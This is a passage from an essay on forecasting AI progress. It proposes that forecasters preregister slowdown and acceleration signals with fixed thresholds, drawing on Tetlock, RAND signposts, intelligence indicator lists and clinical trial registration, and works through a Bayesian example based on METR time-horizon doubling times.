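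Tetlock found a way to check whether experts believed their own excuses. They often said that a near miss should not count against them, but Collins notes that almost none offered the same excuse to opponents who had predicted something that didn't happen. Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for near misses, but according to LeCompte, only implausibly large adjustments closed the accuracy gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Many experts also misremembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, so an AI forecaster's memory of what would have counted as a slowdown is not a good substitute for a written record.

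These results concern reactions to welcome and unwelcome news, not to slow and fast progress. They suggest that hedgehogs will underreact to a slowdown if they predicted early dates, and to an acceleration if they predicted late ones. They would explain a general neglect of slowdowns only if most prominent forecasters were hedgehogs who expected fast progress. Collins points out that the experts also had little at stake, because nobody was going to shame them publicly. AI forecasters who publish under their own names have more to lose, which could make them keep their promises or defend their mistakes harder.

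### Whether AI forecasters keep their promises

Newer research on how people update their beliefs doesn't clearly suggest a bias toward signals of either slowdown or acceleration. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people underreact to strong signals, which would apply to a clear slowdown and a clear acceleration alike.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) explores the limits of adversarial collaboration among people who forecast AI risk. But most of the questions in the 2023 collaboration stay open until 2030, so researchers can't yet do what Tetlock did and compare how forecasters said they would change their minds with how they actually did.

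A few individual promises can already be checked. Greenblatt kept his by lowering his probabilities after GPT-5, but he had not said in advance by how much, so nobody can calculate a figure comparable to Tetlock's 59% or 19%.

The sceptic in the 2025 online discussion made a promise in the other direction. He said he would become very worried that AGI was near if METR's trend continued, and it did.

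## How to register a slowdown signal in advance

AI forecasters have sometimes promised to change their minds after a particular result, but they have rarely said by how much. Military planners, intelligence analysts and medical researchers also have to commit before they know the outcome, and forecasters can borrow from their methods.

### Signposts in military planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed to help the US Army plan after the end of the Cold War upset many of its assumptions about the future. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that could fail within the planning period. For each of these they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. They also decide what to do now to protect the assumption and to prepare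 for its failure.

One of their examples is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold up. Prices could collapse if European countries dropped an informal rule limiting Soviet suppliers to 35% of their market, which was likely only if relations between NATO and the Soviet Union improved. Signs of a political thaw were therefore signposts for a collapse in gas prices. Similarly, a forecaster who assumes that computing power will keep growing could watch the financing of data centres well before any model release is delayed.

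Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, which is difficult. In one Army scenario, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Neither a single UN peacekeeping mission nor missions in three of the next four conflicts would show that this was happening, so planners have to judge how many are enough. A disappointing AI model raises the same problem, which a forecaster can settle beforehand by requiring, say, a full year of releases before judging whether progress has slowed.

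There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term could prove it works, and that even years of following one plan wouldn't, without a rival plan to compare it with. They call it a success because Army planners found it useful. Signposts also fall short of what a forecast needs, because they have no deadline, so planners don't have to conclude anything from a year without one, and because they lead to actions instead of new probabilities.

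### Indicator lists in intelligence analysis

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes a technique in which intelligence analysts list, for each possible future, the events they would expect to see if it were coming true. They review the lists regularly and favour the future with the most matching events.

Counting events treats them all as equally informative, which they rarely are. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, more strictly defines an indicator of X as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without X. That keeps false alarms rare, but a forecaster also needs to know how often the indicator appears when X is true. Suppose an indicator appears in 30% of slow years for AI and 3% of other years, and a forecaster gives a slow year a 20% chance. Seeing the indicator should raise that to 71%. Not seeing it should lower it only to 15%, because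 most slow years wouldn't produce the indicator either.

Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that intelligence agencies had hardly tested methods of this kind. The few earlier studies had mixed results. In one of two experiments published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate, but in the other it had little effect. A 2004 experiment found that a related technique reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional intelligence background. None of these experiments tested indicator lists.

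In a sample of 20 intelligence papers from 2013, five presented alternative scenarios, but most of the five gave no concrete indicators of which scenario was becoming more likely. The OECD's and Britain's scenarios for AI also lack such indicators.

Artner and colleagues add that indicators depend on precedents, which may not foreshadow a sharp break with the past. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects intelligence agencies follow. The one clear slow period in METR's data ended within months, so forecasters have to estimate what a long slowdown would look like.

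### Preregistration in science

A scientist who preregisters a study publishes the hypothesis, the main measure and the planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most impressive result, or to drop a failed study without telling anyone.

The evidence for preregistration is stronger. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart treatments and dietary supplements. Before registration became standard around 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other research practices changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but its size suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on researchers' freedom to choose their outcomes after seeing the results.

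Registration helps less if nobody compares the results with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had omitted or added outcomes in ways that needed correcting.

Medical researchers can choose how many patients to recruit and repeat a trial if the result is unclear. AI forecasters can't repeat 2027, have perhaps five leading models to measure, and depend on a test that somebody else controls. They therefore have a much greater need for rules about what happens if the measure can no longer be used. Researchers who preregister a study also specify how they will analyse the result, but usually not how far it should change anyone's beliefs.

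### A procedure for forecasters

1. List the assumptions that the forecast rests on. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, calls a plan's most important assumptions "load-bearing". For a forecast, the test is whether the date would change if the assumption failed. Todd, for instance, based his March 2025 essay on the claim that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer, and the software that turns models into agents. If the list gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping the assumptions with the highest product of importance and probability of failure.

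2. Choose a measure for each assumption, and name its version and publisher. Experts can suggest candidates. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described evidence that would considerably change their views, and coding ability came up most often. One wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and another a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. A forecaster would have to attach a test to each of these and ask what its absence by a certain date would mean.

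3. State what the fast and slow views predict for each measure. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% that an explosion of AI self-improvement before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gave it about 20%. Erdil predicted that by next year AI would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, presumably expects that as well, so success at games would do little to show which of them was right.

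4. Set thresholds in both directions, far enough apart that noise alone will rarely cross either of them.

5. Fix a date for the verdict and name a judge with no stake in it. Costa recommends that forecasters also freeze their scoring method beforehand and report the exact model, tools and computing budget behind each measurement.

6. Write down the new forecast for every possible outcome, including the outcome that the judge can't reach a verdict. Check that these forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present one.

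7. Publish every result, even if it leaves the forecast unchanged. Otherwise a forecaster could register ten signals and mention only the three that turned out well.

### A worked entry

In an earlier example, a forecaster whose median date for the Automated Coder was the end of 2028 promised to move that date later if the doubling time for 2027 was longer than seven months. The entry below includes that promise and adds a threshold for faster progress. All its probabilities are illustrative.

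The claim is that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028. The starting probability is 50%, because that date is the forecaster's median. The measure is the doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon, on the version of the test in use on 1 January 2027. A named statistician estimates the doubling time from the last record-setting model of 2026 and every record-setting model of 2027, and announces the verdict by 31 March 2028.

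The thresholds depend on how noisy the fit will be. With a new record every three months, it will include about five models. A true doubling time of four months means growth of 0.25 doublings a month. If METR measures each model about as precisely as it measured Claude Opus 4.5, with a standard error of 0.54 doublings, the standard error of the growth rate is

0.54 / √90 ≈ 0.057 doublings a month

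where 90 is the sum of the squared distances, in months, between the five release dates and their average. The 95% range for the growth rate is then about 0.14 to 0.36, which corresponds to doubling times between 7.2 months and 2.8. Thresholds of three and seven months are therefore near the limits of what noise could produce if the pace stayed at four months.

With wide thresholds, the forecaster will miss some real slowdowns. If the true doubling time rose to eight months, the fitted figure would exceed seven only about 62% of the time. The chances in the table have to allow for this, because they refer to the figure the statistician will announce, not the true pace.

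| Outcome | Fitted doubling time | Chance if the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028 | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance | New probability of arrival by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Under 3 months | 30% | 10% | 20% | 75% |
| On trend | 3 to 7 months | 60% | 50% | 55% | 54.5% |
| Slower | Over 7 months | 10% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

For the "slower" row, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability of (0.5 × 0.10) / 0.25, or 20%. The three new probabilities average back to the starting point:

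0.20 × 75 + 0.55 × 54.5 + 0.25 × 20 = 15 + 30 + 5 = 50

An on-trend year raises the forecast by 4.5 points because a slowdown was a real possibility and didn't happen. If the forecaster instead treated "on trend" as no news and stayed at 50%, the average would be 47.5%, so the present forecast of 50% would be too high by the forecaster's own estimates.

This question is worth about 11% of the maximum on the measure of information value that the adversarial collaboration used. The forecaster can also publish a new median date for each outcome, perhaps mid-2028, November 2028 and the end of 2030. The probabilities are better for checking consistency, because their weighted average must equal the current forecast, while the medians' need not.

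Critics can now dispute particular numbers. One might argue that a slow 2027 would be weaker evidence against the forecast because AI could still speed up its own development in 2028. If so, the chance of a "slower" result in a world where the Automated Coder arrives on time might be 20% instead of 10%, and a slow year should lower the forecast to only 33%.

Under this entry, a fitted doubling time of 6.9 months would leave the forecast at 54.5%, but one of 7.1 months would cut it to 20%. The forecaster can reduce this awkward jump by using more bands, or remove it by publishing the chance of every possible doubling time under each view.

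### When the measure breaks

METR introduced new tasks twice in 2026, and its test reached its ceiling in May, so the entry needs rules for such events.

If METR replaces the test but keeps running the old version, the statistician should use the old one. Otherwise the verdict has to rely on models that METR has tested on both versions. If a new version stretches the scale as much as Costa estimates Time Horizon 1.1 did, a doubling time of six months on the new test would correspond to about 7.2 months on the old one, which is over the threshold. But Costa's confidence interval for the stretch gives a range of 6.1 to 8.3 months, so the statistician should declare no verdict. To avoid this, Costa recommends testing models from several families, and from across the old range of scores, on both versions. METR could do this before it retires a test.

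When a model reaches the test's ceiling, its score is only a minimum, though that minimum may be high enough to rule out a slowdown. If it isn't, there is no verdict, but reaching the ceiling may still be informative. Suppose a model is three times as likely to reach the ceiling if the Automated Coder is coming by the end of 2028 as if it isn't. Reaching the ceiling should then raise the forecast from 50% to 75%. The table therefore needs a row for "no verdict", and the other rows have to change so that the average stays at 50%.

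Companies might also stop releasing their best models or refuse to let METR test them. The entry could require at least four measured models, with no verdict if there are fewer. A lack of new measurements would be hard to interpret, because a company might be hiding a disappointing model or keeping a very strong one for its own use. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, two participants said a key milestone would be companies keeping models internal for a competitive edge. A forecaster who agrees should say beforehand how much a year without new measurements would change the forecast.

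A pause of three months or more cancels the entry, as in the earlier example. An export rule is harder to classify because it slows only some companies. It should cancel the entry only if it restricts a company that was setting the records.

Treating political events separately makes sense because forecasters predict them less accurately than technical progress. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI develops, and that people with good records on AI capabilities have much worse ones on these subjects. In Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions held up and most of the political ones didn't. But some government will probably introduce a new AI rule every year, and if any new rule can cancel an entry, few entries will ever be judged right or wrong.

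Finally, the forecaster may adopt a new model before the result arrives. The remedy is to publish both the forecast that the registered numbers imply and the new model's forecast. Had the AI Futures Project done this in April 2026, readers could have seen how much of its change in forecast came from new test results and how much from its lower requirement for an Automated Coder.

### Objections to fixed thresholds

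Once a threshold is public, people can game it. AI companies might train their models for the test, which is a reason to prefer measures with secret tasks and to register more than one measure. Forecasters might choose thresholds they never expect to be crossed, but the published probabilities make this easy to spot. An opponent can also fill in the same table, as the two camps in the adversarial collaboration did for each other's cruxes.

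A more serious problem is that a list of signals covers only what its author thought of. For example, the seven-month rule would have signalled a slowdown in 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic responses to indicators, but value them for organising regular assessments and giving people a shared vocabulary.

But a registered signal only fixes the response to one result. A forecaster who followed the rule in 2024 could have moved the dates earlier again within months and written a dated note explaining why. If, over several years, registered signals moved a forecast in both directions while unplanned changes always moved it earlier, these notes would give readers good reason to suspect the unplanned changes.

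Registration also takes time. In nearly all of Artner and colleagues' interviews, people said many intelligence analysts found structured techniques too slow, especially for work with short deadlines. Supporters answered that using the techniques early saves editing time later. The worked entry needs seven numbers: two thresholds, the starting probability, and two chances under each view (the third chance follows from the other two). Choosing them carefully might take a day or two, and a forecaster could reuse most of the rules for broken measures.

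AI could reduce the cost further by giving a second opinion on the probabilities in every entry. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI systems now match the best people on traditional forecasting questions. But the entries depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely the Automated Coder is if the doubling time exceeds seven months, and Alexander says AI forecasters have yet to prove they can make these.

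### Existing registers

The closest thing to a public register is AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records prominent predictions about AI and grades them against dated evidence. By early September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts. The one that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

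A success rate of one in five makes AI progress look disappointing, but Todd's review found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Selection probably explains the difference, because AI Forecast Ledger sets out to record the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. Its scorecard shows whether each prediction came true, but not how much a miss should change the forecaster's expectations.

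Other sources provide some of the missing elements. Epoch AI publishes a dated range for the next record on its index, the AI Futures Project grades its old predictions in a public spreadsheet, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked for forecasts conditional on slow progress. The AI Watersheds project appears to have published no indicators or results by early December 2026.

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 20% chance that the year-end time horizon would be below about 15 hours. To make this a registered slowdown signal, Cotra would only have had to add which longer-term forecast such a result would change, and what the new number would be.
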